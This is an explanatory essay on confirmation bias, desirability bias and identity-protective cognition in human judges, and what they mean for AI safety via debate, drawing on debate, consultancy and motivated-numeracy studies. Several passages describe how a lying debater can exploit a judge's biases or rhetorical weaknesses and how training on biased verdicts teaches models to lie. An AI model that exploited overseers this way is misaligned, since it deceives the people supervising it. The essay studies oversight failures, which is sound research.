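# Belief-congruence and motivated reasoning in human and model judges of adversarial arguments

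## What is a belief-congruent judge?

A belief-congruent judge rates arguments more favourably when their conclusion matches what the judge already believes. Psychologists studied this habit for decades before anyone proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge may know little about the subject, but the hope is that each system will expose the other's mistakes. Belief-congruence matters here because developers would train the systems on the judge's verdicts, so the systems would learn to produce whatever arguments win with the judge.

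### Debate and consultancy

The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to reward an AI system for good behaviour when people can no longer efficiently tell whether its behaviour is good. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether the code will run.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game to address the problem in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents improve by playing against themselves, as Go programs do. In the paper's toy example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes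 Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans toward Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point alone but can follow both. The judge also doesn't have to consider everything about Alaska and Bali, because two strong opponents will have steered the debate toward the deciding consideration.

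The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick computations can check proposed answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, which includes everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs. The judge in that proof is an algorithm with no opinion about the answer before the debate starts, so the proof doesn't establish whether honesty still wins when the judge has one.

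Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this baseline. In standard consultancy, the adviser is randomly assigned the right answer or a wrong one, so a judge who always defers does no better than chance. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that people outside the laboratory often know, or assume, that the system is usually right. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. This is a harder baseline for debate to beat, because a judge who defers to a good adviser will usually be right.

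### Three things that look alike

Every judge starts with a prior belief about how likely each answer is before hearing any arguments, and using that belief is not a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change belief, multiplies the prior odds of an answer by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how much more probable the evidence is if this answer is true than if the other is. For example, a judge might start with odds of 2 to 9 on the true answer, a probability of 0.18. If she hears arguments that favour it 3 to 1, her odds rise to 2 to 3, a probability of 0.40, and she still picks the wrong answer. She looks stubborn, but she has weighed the arguments exactly as she should. Another independent round of the same strength would raise her probability to 0.67, and she would pick the true answer.

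Confirmation bias begins when a judge's prior belief also affects how much weight she gives the evidence. Suppose she finds the conclusion unlikely, reads the arguments as weak for that reason, and counts them as 1.5 to 1. She has now counted her prior belief twice, and she ends at 0.25. *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, a post from the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group on values and factual belief, argues that such a judge will still come to more accurate beliefs, but more slowly. With the numbers above, she needs four rounds of fresh arguments to pass 0.5, while the unbiased judge needs two.

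In motivated reasoning, a goal rather than the prior belief determines how much weight a judge gives evidence. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, defines it as an unconscious tendency to fit one's assessment of facts to some goal other than finding out whether they are true, such as keeping a good opinion of oneself or excusing one's own selfish behaviour. A judge who gives evidence more weight because she wants its conclusion to be true shows desirability bias. If she does so to keep her beliefs in line with those of her group, it is called identity-protective cognition.

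Identity-protective cognition is easily mistaken for confirmation bias. A partisan's loyalties shape both her prior beliefs and how she reads new evidence, so the two line up even if neither causes the other. Kahan calls this correlation spurious because a third variable, loyalty, produces it. The difference should matter to anyone trying to correct the judge, because evidence that changes a prior belief will also weaken confirmation bias but leave the loyalty unchanged.

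Telling either error from a proper use of prior beliefs is even harder. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time (it was right on 75% of the questions). Their confidence in its answer rose after checking, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read this as confirmation bias, and one participant's explanation that "more often than not, AI is correct" supports that reading. This is a good prior, but it belonged in the estimate the participant gave before searching, and using it again afterwards counts it twice. However, a search that finds no contradiction is weak evidence that there is none to find, and participants moved less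 toward GPT-4 when it was wrong than when it was right. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise came from bias.

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) avoids this difficulty. The experiment first elicits the median of a person's beliefs about a politically charged quantity, which is the value the person thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The person then receives a message that the truth is above or below that median. Since the person considers both messages equally likely to be true, an unbiased reasoner would learn nothing about the source's honesty from either one. Subjects nevertheless judged the sources in a politically motivated way, on topics that included immigration, crime and gun laws.

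### A model in log-odds

One equation is enough to keep these cases apart:

log-odds of an answer = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the arguments + *m*

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Zero means even odds, positive numbers favour the answer and negative numbers count against it. Without *m*, the equation is Bayes' rule. The preference term *m* is the shift toward the judge's preferred answer beyond what the evidence justifies. It is positive if the equation concerns that answer and negative if it concerns the rival. "Preferred" can mean already believed, as in confirmation bias, or wished for, as in motivated reasoning. With natural logarithms, an *m* of size 1.5 shifts the judge as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 to 1.

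Say the prior odds are even and the arguments favour the true answer 3 to 1, which adds 1.10. Three judges hear the same debate:

| Judge | Log prior odds | Arguments | *m* | Sum | Probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the true answer to be true | 0 | +1.10 | +1.5 | +2.60 | 0.93 |
| Has no preference | 0 | +1.10 | 0 | +1.10 | 0.75 |
| Wants the true answer to be false | 0 | +1.10 | −1.5 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

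With even prior odds, a judge has no earlier belief to confirm, so *m* here must be a wish or a loyalty. The judge who wants the answer to be false hears arguments in its favour and ends up thinking it less likely than before. Her 0.40 is also the figure that the judge with prior odds of 2 to 9 reached without any error, so an experimenter can't tell the two apart from their verdicts without knowing each judge's prior odds. The judge at 0.93 picks the right answer, but with more confidence than the arguments warrant, and she would have picked the other one if she had wanted the answer to be false.

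A fixed *m* is a simplification. It fits the judge who counted 3 to 1 as 1.5 to 1, whose *m* was 0.69 toward the answer she already believed. Strong enough arguments outweigh a fixed *m*. But if a judge simply dismisses unwelcome evidence, *m* grows as fast as the evidence does, and no opposing argument can persuade them. Only experiments can show which kind real judges resemble.

### When the error follows the truth

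How much damage *m* does depends on how often the judge's preferred answer is true over many questions. An error is truth-independent if the preferred answer is true as often as it is false, and truth-correlated if the preferred answer tends to be false or tends to be true.

When the prior odds are even, *m* is 1.5 and the arguments have a strength of 3 to 1, the arguments favour the true answer on three questions in four over the long run, so an unbiased judge who follows them is right 75% of the time. The biased judge always picks the answer she prefers, because her bias of 1.5 exceeds the arguments' log odds of 1.10. If her preferences have nothing to do with the truth, she is right half the time and the debate achieves nothing. If she prefers the false answer on three questions in four, she is right on 25% of them, and debaters who train on her verdicts learn to lie. If her preferred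 answer happens to be true nine times in ten, she beats the unbiased judge, but a leaning that reliable is really information, and a judge who knew about it would include it in the prior odds.

Errors can be independent of the truth without being random. In a post on how to strengthen debate, researchers at UK AISI distinguish noise in human answers, which a protocol can overcome by collecting enough of them, from systematic error, which remains however many are collected. For example, a party loyalist who hears the same debate twice has the same *m* both times.

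Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured a push designed to be independent of the truth. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, using repeated emphasis on an early claim, length, fallacies, or jargon. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever suspect that side accused. Their statistical model has the same form as the equation above, a baseline in log-odds plus a signed push, and if the baseline is near even, their result corresponds to a push of about 0.35. That figure describes how verdicts split across a group of judges, not how far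 any one judge moves. It probably overstates the effect of the rhetoric, since Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models. They left out confirmation bias, which depends on beliefs the judge already holds, because it is hard to induce through text alone.

Debate may turn a judge's truth-independent weaknesses into truth-correlated ones, because the liar chooses the lie. Irving and colleagues give a small demonstration that involved no humans. Their judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the pixels instead, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. The liar could commit to any of the nine wrong digits and was counted as winning the image if any of them worked. The judge's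 mistakes had been scattered fairly widely with random pixels, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, since it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was an artefact of the rules, which let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels and so kept the honest one from pointing to the gaps that rule out an 8. But a liar facing a human judge with known sympathies can also choose the lie most likely to succeed, unless the experiment fixes both answers in advance.

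### Human bias as an open question

The 2018 paper raised this worry in a section titled "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues listed possible remedies, including majority votes, extra weight for better judges, and training. They also expected skilled debaters to try to change the judge's bias directly, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt if it isn't.

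Irving and Askell (2019) made this a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They described debate as an amplifier. Debates could end up unbiased even with a biased judge, if she is willing to adjust once someone points the bias out. But a judge with too much confirmation bias might happily accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it is wrong, in which case a debater's best strategy is to exploit her. They therefore suggested that there is a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They called this only an intuition, and noted that the range of ability between failure and success could be very large, or that the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They did not claim to know whether people are above or below it.

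Irving and Askell posed seven questions to test by experiment. They asked how good people are at judging by default, whether good judges can be identified, whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, and whether training can improve it. They also asked which questions people judge best, which restrictions on debaters make judging easier, and whether groups judge better than individuals. Because the language models of 2019 could not hold a serious debate, Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well. UK AISI's agenda builds its list of open problems on theirs, and names idiosyncratic priors and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error.

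Biased judges are especially hard to test because the experimenter has to know the right answer to score a judge. Irving and Askell warned that reliable answers are hard to find on subjects where people disagree sharply, which are the subjects a test of ethical bias would have to cover. They suggested using partial knowledge instead. In a well-known field experiment, economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés under randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Most people would agree that the name should make no difference, even though nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called back. An experimenter could therefore add a few steps of debate about each applicant and see whether the gap in replies shrinks.

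## Do people lean toward what they already believe or toward what they want to be true?

On most questions, a judge's existing beliefs and her wishes shift the preference term *m* in the same direction. People tend to think well of themselves and their prospects, so good news about either usually confirms what they thought and bad news usually contradicts it. So when someone dismisses bad news, an observer can't tell whether she found it unwelcome or just implausible.

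### Kunda's two kinds of goal

Early social psychologists assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that all of the experiments could be explained without appealing to wishes. A student who credits her ability when she passes and blames the exam when she fails might be protecting her pride, or she might have had good reason to expect to pass. Some theorists concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two explanations.

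Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had neglected how a wish could affect reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular one. Both work through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories, rules and ways of weighing evidence a person uses. Someone who wants to believe she will succeed academically may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, and may come up with a theory of why her personality suits study. She doesn't notice that she could have used other memories to argue the opposite, so she keeps what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, called an "illusion of objectivity".

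Kunda argues that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and otherwise accept the unwelcome one. Strong arguments can therefore overcome *m* on this account. But a debate may weaken this constraint, because one of the two debaters always supplies a justification for the answer the judge wants.

Kunda also reviewed experiments that strengthened accuracy goals. In a simulated murder trial, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their beliefs to others gave less undue weight to whatever evidence came first, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. In another experiment, however, people who expected to justify themselves were more easily distracted by irrelevant details. The subjects in these studies also had no reason to prefer one conclusion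 over another, so the studies can't show whether a wish for accuracy would outweigh a wish for a particular answer.

### An election that separated hope from expectation

To separate wishes from beliefs, an experimenter needs a question on which many people expect one answer and want another. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) used the 2016 US presidential election. Many supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win. For them, a poll with Clinton ahead was unwelcome but confirmed what they believed, and the reverse was true of a poll with Trump ahead. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and began collecting data on 26 September, six weeks before the vote.

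Tappin and colleagues recruited 900 US residents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant named the candidate they wanted to win, then moved a pointer along a scale from Clinton to Trump to show whom they expected to win and how confidently. People who wanted neither candidate, or who left the pointer exactly in the middle, couldn't continue. Tappin and colleagues balanced recruitment so that about half the participants wanted and expected the same candidate to win and half did not. After they removed people who failed an attention check or met other exclusion criteria, 406 people remained in the matched group and 405 in the mismatched group. The mismatched group consisted of 314 Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win and 91 Clinton supporters who expected Trump to win.

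After an unrelated questionnaire, each participant read a short passage about national polls, with a bar chart. The passage presented either Clinton or Trump, chosen at random, as the likely winner. Both versions were believable because the real polls were close. Participants then moved the pointer again. Their updating score was the distance it moved toward the candidate shown as the likely winner, in hundredths of the scale, and was negative if it moved the other way.

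Participants moved further toward the polls when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. The effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.04 (90% interval 0.02 to 0.06), so the match between polls and wishes accounted for about 4% of the variation in updating that the other factors did not explain. The match between polls and expectations had a larger effect, 0.09, but in the opposite direction to confirmation bias, with participants moving further when the polls contradicted their expectations.

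The scale may explain much of this second result. Many participants started at or near one end of it, so confirming polls could hardly move them further. When Tappin and colleagues looked only at the 370 participants with less extreme confidence, the median update was 2.01 points for polls that contradicted expectations and 1.78 for polls that confirmed them, a difference that chance could easily produce. These participants still updated more in response to welcome polls than unwelcome ones (3.08 points against 0.71). Trump supporters had seemed to show more desirability bias than the other camp, but that difference also shrank once the researchers excluded people who had started out almost certain.

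The wish had a detectable but small effect, a little over two points on a 100-point scale in that subgroup. The evidence against confirmation bias is weaker because it depends on an unplanned analysis and a simulation of 2,000 scores based on the 189 least confident participants, which adds no information beyond their original responses. The researchers also measured only how far beliefs moved, and acknowledged that confirmation bias might still affect how people search for evidence or rate its quality.

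No direct replication seems to have been published, and the related evidence is mixed. Tappin and colleagues cite an experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao that separated wishes from expectations in people's beliefs about themselves and found the same pattern. But Thaler lists eight studies in which people received partly informative good or bad news, and only three found that people learned more from the good news. He suspects that people's general tendency to underreact to informative news, whether good or bad, obscured the effect of their wishes.

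A study of climate beliefs, by contrast, suggests that people lean toward what they already believe. Strong believers in human-caused warming adjusted their estimates more when they heard that temperatures would rise faster than they had thought, which was bad news but fitted their beliefs. Tappin and colleagues suggest that committed campaigners welcome being proved right. That may be so, but if researchers can decide afterwards which news was welcome, almost any result will fit desirability bias. Researchers need to ask participants which outcome they want before showing them the evidence, as Tappin and colleagues did with the election.

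### When distrust is reasonable

The election experiment randomly assigned polls but not participants' hopes, so even if those hopes were carefully measured, something else may explain how people responded. For example, people who hoped for Trump may also have trusted pollsters less, which would have given them a reason to discount polls that favoured Clinton besides wanting them to be wrong.

A judge with no stake in the answer can still reasonably distrust a source that disagrees with her. Suppose she thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and that a source is equally likely to be always right or merely guessing. If the source confirms the claim, Bayes' rule raises her probability that it is always right from 0.50 to 0.62. If the source denies the claim, that probability falls to 0.29. Yet she gives both messages the same weight when judging the claim itself, a likelihood ratio of 3 to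 1 in either direction. An experimenter who recorded only her ratings of the source would wrongly conclude that she was biased.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs fail to isolate the effect of political motivation. In one, which they call outcome switching, participants read about the same research methods, but the reported conclusion is either one their political side likes or one it dislikes. In the other, they read the same information, endorsed by a source on either their own side or the opposing one. Researchers then attribute any difference in ratings to motive. But the switch also changes other things that affect reasoning, such as how plausible the conclusion seems or how credible the endorser is. The designs therefore violate the excludability assumption,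 which holds that the treatment affects the outcome only through the cause under study.

Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly found that research on climate opinion is equally consistent with two explanations: people may have a directional motive, meaning they reason toward a conclusion they favor, or they may want accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible. They point out that a communicator has to change or satisfy a directional motive, but can address honest distrust only by finding evidence that meets the listener's standards.

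Confirmation bias may also arise without any wish for a claim to be true. Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning*, consider a person who learns about a claim and the reliability of its source at the same time, so that the two beliefs come to depend on each other. In their example, Alice has no view on vaccine safety until her neighbour Bob starts telling her every week that vaccines are dangerous. If Bob is unreliable, she loses most of her reason to worry, so she ought to remember how much her worry depends on trusting him. Keeping track of every such dependency would take an unrealistic amount of memory, so Pilgrim and colleagues propose that people store the beliefs separately, as if they were independent.

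The error from this shortcut grows with repetition. Suppose Alice starts with even odds on the claim and, as before, even odds that Bob is always right rather than guessing. After he has repeated his warning four times, an exact Bayesian reasoner would put the probability of danger at 0.94. If Alice treats her beliefs about the claim and about Bob as independent after each conversation, she reaches 0.996. Her growing belief in the claim makes Bob seem more reliable, which strengthens the belief further, and she forgets that both rest on the same conversations. If an equally unfamiliar source then tells her that vaccines are safe, the exact reasoner falls to 0.85, but Alice falls only to 0.99.

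Pilgrim and colleagues show that their model can produce five patterns that psychologists count as confirmation bias, including harsher scrutiny of opposing evidence and a preference for sources that agree. The model doesn't establish how much of people's confirmation bias arises this way, but it does provide a mechanism that doesn't depend on what they want to be true. That mechanism less easily explains why someone who expects Clinton to win but hopes for Trump would respond more to polls that favour Trump, unless she also happens to trust those polls more.

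### What a study has to measure

To rule out reasonable inference as the explanation for a change of belief, a study has to record what each participant expects, what they want, and how far they trust the source, all before they see the evidence. Trust determines the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the participant thinks the source is to say something if it is true than if it is false. If the experimenter doesn't know this ratio, almost any change of belief could be correct. Even with these measurements, what participants want may be correlated with something the study didn't measure. Merola reports in a conference abstract, *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, that scholars now mostly agree on the need to manipulate the wish itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

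Another solution is to fix the likelihood ratio by design. Thaler did this by comparing the truth with each participant's median guess, which makes the ratio exactly 1 and rules out both confirmation bias and distrust. About 1,000 American participants knew that each message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that never did. They rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). Ratings on neutral topics fell in between, and the result held in a preregistered replication a year later.

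This is the strongest evidence here that wishes alone can distort judgement, though the distortion was modest. If the ratings were centred on one half, a 9-point gap would correspond to an *m* of about 0.18 in each direction, the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1. The distortion also tended to lead participants away from the truth, since they trusted false messages on the political topics 6.0 points more than true ones. Thaler attributes this to past motivated reasoning, which had already pushed their guesses too far in the direction they liked, so a message that encouraged them to go further was usually false. A debate between two answers on either side of a judge's own estimate could have the same problem.

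These messages were artificial, however. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. Their test relies on the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in. If a piece of information makes people want a conclusion to be true, and that wish distorts how they read what follows, the information should have more effect when it comes first. In their first study, participants read reasons for and against real ballot propositions and learned, before or after the reasons, which party's politicians supported them. The order made no detectable difference. Participants rated reasons that fitted their prior beliefs as more persuasive, but the earlier calculation shows that this pattern is compatible with honest inference.

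The second study randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, stated support for the proposition was about 7% higher in the group that had to defend it than in the group that had to oppose it. The difference rose to nearly 12% among participants who knew their side beforehand. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may do more than partisanship to trigger motivated reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for debate, since a judge evaluates arguments but doesn't make them. But the first study could detect only wishes that the endorsement created. Participants who already cared about the outcome would have had the same wish while reading the reasons, whether they saw the endorsement before or after them. Thaler also found a bias in people who were only evaluating.

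### A judge who expects one answer and wants the other

Suppose a judge thinks answer A is three times as likely as answer B, but hopes that B is true. Confirmation bias would push her toward A and desirability bias toward B. The table gives the probability she assigns to A after a debate, using an illustrative magnitude of 0.5 for *m*. A positive *m* favours A.

| Judge | *m* | Arguments favour B 3 to 1 | Arguments favour A 3 to 1 |
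|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Desirability bias | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

If the arguments support A, all three judges pick A, so their verdicts can't be used to detect bias. The verdicts differ only when the arguments go against her expectation of A and bring her close to even odds. If she had both expected and wanted A, both biases would have pushed her toward A, and it would have been impossible to tell them apart from any verdict.

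Debate is a cleaner test than polls in one respect, because if the same AI system plays both sides, the judge can't use its track record to trust one debater more than the other. She may still reasonably doubt a claim she can't check when it supports the less likely answer, so an experimenter would need to ask how much she trusts such claims, as well as what she hopes and expects.

When she needs protection also depends on which bias she has. If A is true, confirmation bias helps her keep the right answer, while desirability bias gives the dishonest debater an advantage. If B is true, the effects are reversed. The election experiment suggests that her hopes would matter more than her expectations, though it used a single passage about polls rather than an exchange of arguments.

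In a long debate, enough good arguments for B would eventually convince the judge, and confirmation bias would then favour B. A judge with desirability bias who wants B to be true leans toward it from the start, and keeps doing so even after she is convinced of A.

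## Does group identity bend judgement, and does reasoning skill make it worse?

It is less obvious why a voter would hope that a ban on concealed handguns raises crime, or lowers it, than why she would hope that her candidate wins. Identity-protective cognition offers an explanation, which is that she has reasons to keep sharing the view held by the people she depends on.

### What a wrong belief costs

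Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, explain this by the personal consequences of holding a belief. Being wrong about climate change harms an ordinary citizen very little, because her vote and purchases are too small to change the climate or policy. But if she abandons the view that prevails among her friends and coworkers, she may lose their trust, her standing and even her livelihood. Reading the evidence her group's way can therefore serve her interests, and Kahan and colleagues call this expressively rational. It is still collectively harmful, since a society of people who all do it will be slow to agree on facts that affect them all.

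They also think this pressure is rare. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics work or whether mobile phone radiation is dangerous. The pressure begins only when a position on a fact becomes a sign of which side a person is on. If so, judges should be free of it on most questions developers would want to ask them, such as whether a piece of code will run.

The argument that people risk more by dissenting from their group than by being wrong fits a citizen better than a judge in a debate. A judge who earns a bonus for accuracy, and whose friends never see her verdict, can dissent without social risk but loses the bonus if she is wrong. Yet the participants in Kahan and colleagues' experiment answered an online survey, presumably out of their friends' sight, and still leaned toward their side. If loyalty explains that result, the habit of siding with one's group must persist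 even without a social incentive. A language model has no friends to lose, though experimenters can assign it a partisan identity in a prompt.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The experiment tested this theory against a simpler one, that people disagree about science because they understand it poorly. If the simpler theory is right, people who reason well should disagree less. But they may disagree more if the cause is group loyalty, because they are better at finding support for what their group believes.

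In spring 2013, the polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 US adults for the study. They took a nine-question test of numeracy, which covers both skill with numbers and the disposition to think carefully about them, and answered 3.7 questions correctly on average. Each then read about one fictional study. In some versions, medical researchers had tested a new skin cream and reported results like these:

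| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the new cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. The right method is to compare the proportions who improved. Of the 298 treated patients, 223 (75%) improved, compared with 107 of the 128 untreated patients (84%), so patients did worse with the cream. Two tempting shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream works. One compares the 223 treated patients who improved with the 75 who didn't, which ignores the untreated patients. The other compares the 223 with the 107 untreated patients who improved, which ignores that more than twice as many patients used the cream as didn't.

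In the other versions, the rows were cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns counted cities where crime had fallen or risen. Kahan and colleagues used the same four numbers in every version and swapped the column headings to change which conclusion the data supported, for both the cream and the ban.

Participants had to say what the study showed, not whether gun bans work, so even someone with good reason to distrust the study could work out what its numbers implied. Honest distrust is therefore a weaker excuse for a wrong answer here than in experiments on source credibility, although a person might sensibly check her arithmetic twice when the result is surprising.

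Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Numerate people did better on the skin cream version whatever their politics, and 75% of those in the top tenth for numeracy found the right answer, but only 57% of that group did on the gun ban version. Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. Among the more numerate, partisans whose side was favoured by the gun data were 45 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than partisans whose side it contradicted. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. The gap was therefore 20 points wider among the more numerate, but this estimate has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be quite small.

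The model also gives the advantage that high numeracy brought, in percentage points, for each kind of participant:

| | Right answer suited their side | Right answer suited the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | +21 (±16) | +3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | +32 (±20) | +11 (±20) |

Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people stop thinking sooner when they like the answer. A numerate person accepts the shortcut's wrong answer if it is welcome. If the answer is unwelcome, she keeps going until she works out the proportions, which a less numerate person can't do even if she wants to. On this account, a fixed preference term *m* describes the numerate person poorly, because the size of her error depends on whether the evidence against her side contains a flaw she can find.

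Unexpectedly, participants overall were about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that gun bans increased crime than when the data showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to fail. If so, prior beliefs affected how people read the table, and the experiment can't show how much of the partisan gap those beliefs explain, because it grouped participants by party and ideology rather than by their beliefs about gun bans.

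### What survived replication

Most of the experiment's many replications have not found that numeracy widens the partisan gap. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) had about 3,000 participants. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, say this replication found no general tendency for the effect of ideology to grow with numeracy. Others describe its results as mixed.

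Members of the original team had responded to earlier failures to replicate their result by arguing that small samples of easily recruited volunteers don't represent ordinary Americans. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) addressed this objection by testing 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel drawn at random from the US population. One of the original authors had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each participant saw the original numbers applied to one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

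Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Greater numeracy also improved accuracy, by about as much when the answer suited their politics as when it didn't (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the political gap in accuracy was larger among the less numerate half of participants (19 points) than among the more numerate half (about 2 points), although chance could explain the difference. The confidence interval printed for the overall effect of numeracy (0.035 to 0.077) excludes the estimate itself (0.111), presumably because of a misprint.

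Stagnaro and colleagues also asked participants beforehand for their position on the issue. After adjusting for these prior beliefs, the lean toward the politically welcome answer was still 8.1 points, and a match with prior beliefs added a separate 6.1 points. Political loyalty and prior beliefs therefore seem to bias judgement separately. If accuracy were centred on one half, the 9.3-point gap would correspond to an *m* of about 0.19 in each direction. Thaler's very different experiment implied almost the same value, though this figure describes a group, not any one person.

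Yu and Opfer ran a replication with 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk, and again numeracy did not enlarge the effect of political identity. In an unplanned analysis, they used each person's prior attitude to the gun ban or the skin cream instead of political identity. Numerate people did better than others when the data confirmed their attitude and worse when the data contradicted it, even on the skin cream, which has nothing to do with politics. If real, this effect would be a form of confirmation bias that grows with skill. The evidence is weak, because Stagnaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a larger sample and did not find it. Yu and Opfer's participants were also right 61% of the time when the skin cream data contradicted their attitude and only 37% when the data confirmed it, the opposite of what confirmation bias predicts.

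Results from other countries don't strongly support the original claim either. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy. They report reproducing the effect but found no evidence that the most numerate people were more polarized, which was the surprising part of the original claim. The only successful independent replication that Stagnaro and colleagues list is Nurse and Grant's (2019) Australian study of climate risk, *I’ll See It When I Believe It*.

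Even the basic bias toward congenial answers doesn't appear in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine, and Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well. Few subjects divided the American parties more sharply at the time, so political division over a subject doesn't always lead people to misread data about it. Most of these studies did find the bias, but the claim that reasoning skill increases it depends mainly on the original experiment and is probably wrong as a general rule.

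### Whether left and right are equally biased

In the original experiment, liberals and conservatives appeared about equally biased, in opposite directions. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether they are, and some expect more bias on the right. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Ditto, Liu and colleagues tested this by combining 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. They defined partisan bias as a tendency to rate the same information more favourably when it supports one's political beliefs or allegiances than when it challenges them. The average correlation was 0.245, so whether the information suited a person's politics accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, and the two sides remained similar across political topics and methods.

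Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, deny that these numbers show the two sides to be equally biased. The researchers who ran the 51 experiments had mostly chosen their issues and materials for purposes other than comparing the two sides. For example, a psychologist who wants to demonstrate partisan bias has good reason to pick an issue on which both sides feel strongly and to write materials that provoke them equally. Averaged over many such experiments, the two sides will appear equally biased, even if they differ on issues the researchers didn't pick. Baron and Jost also object that the experiments may have recorded rational updating instead of bias.

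Ditto and colleagues reply in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that the experiments covered many of the central issues in American politics and gave both sides a fair chance to show bias. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it can't establish what would happen with a representative sample of issues, because nobody has drawn one. Ditto and colleagues themselves say that their findings do not settle the debate.

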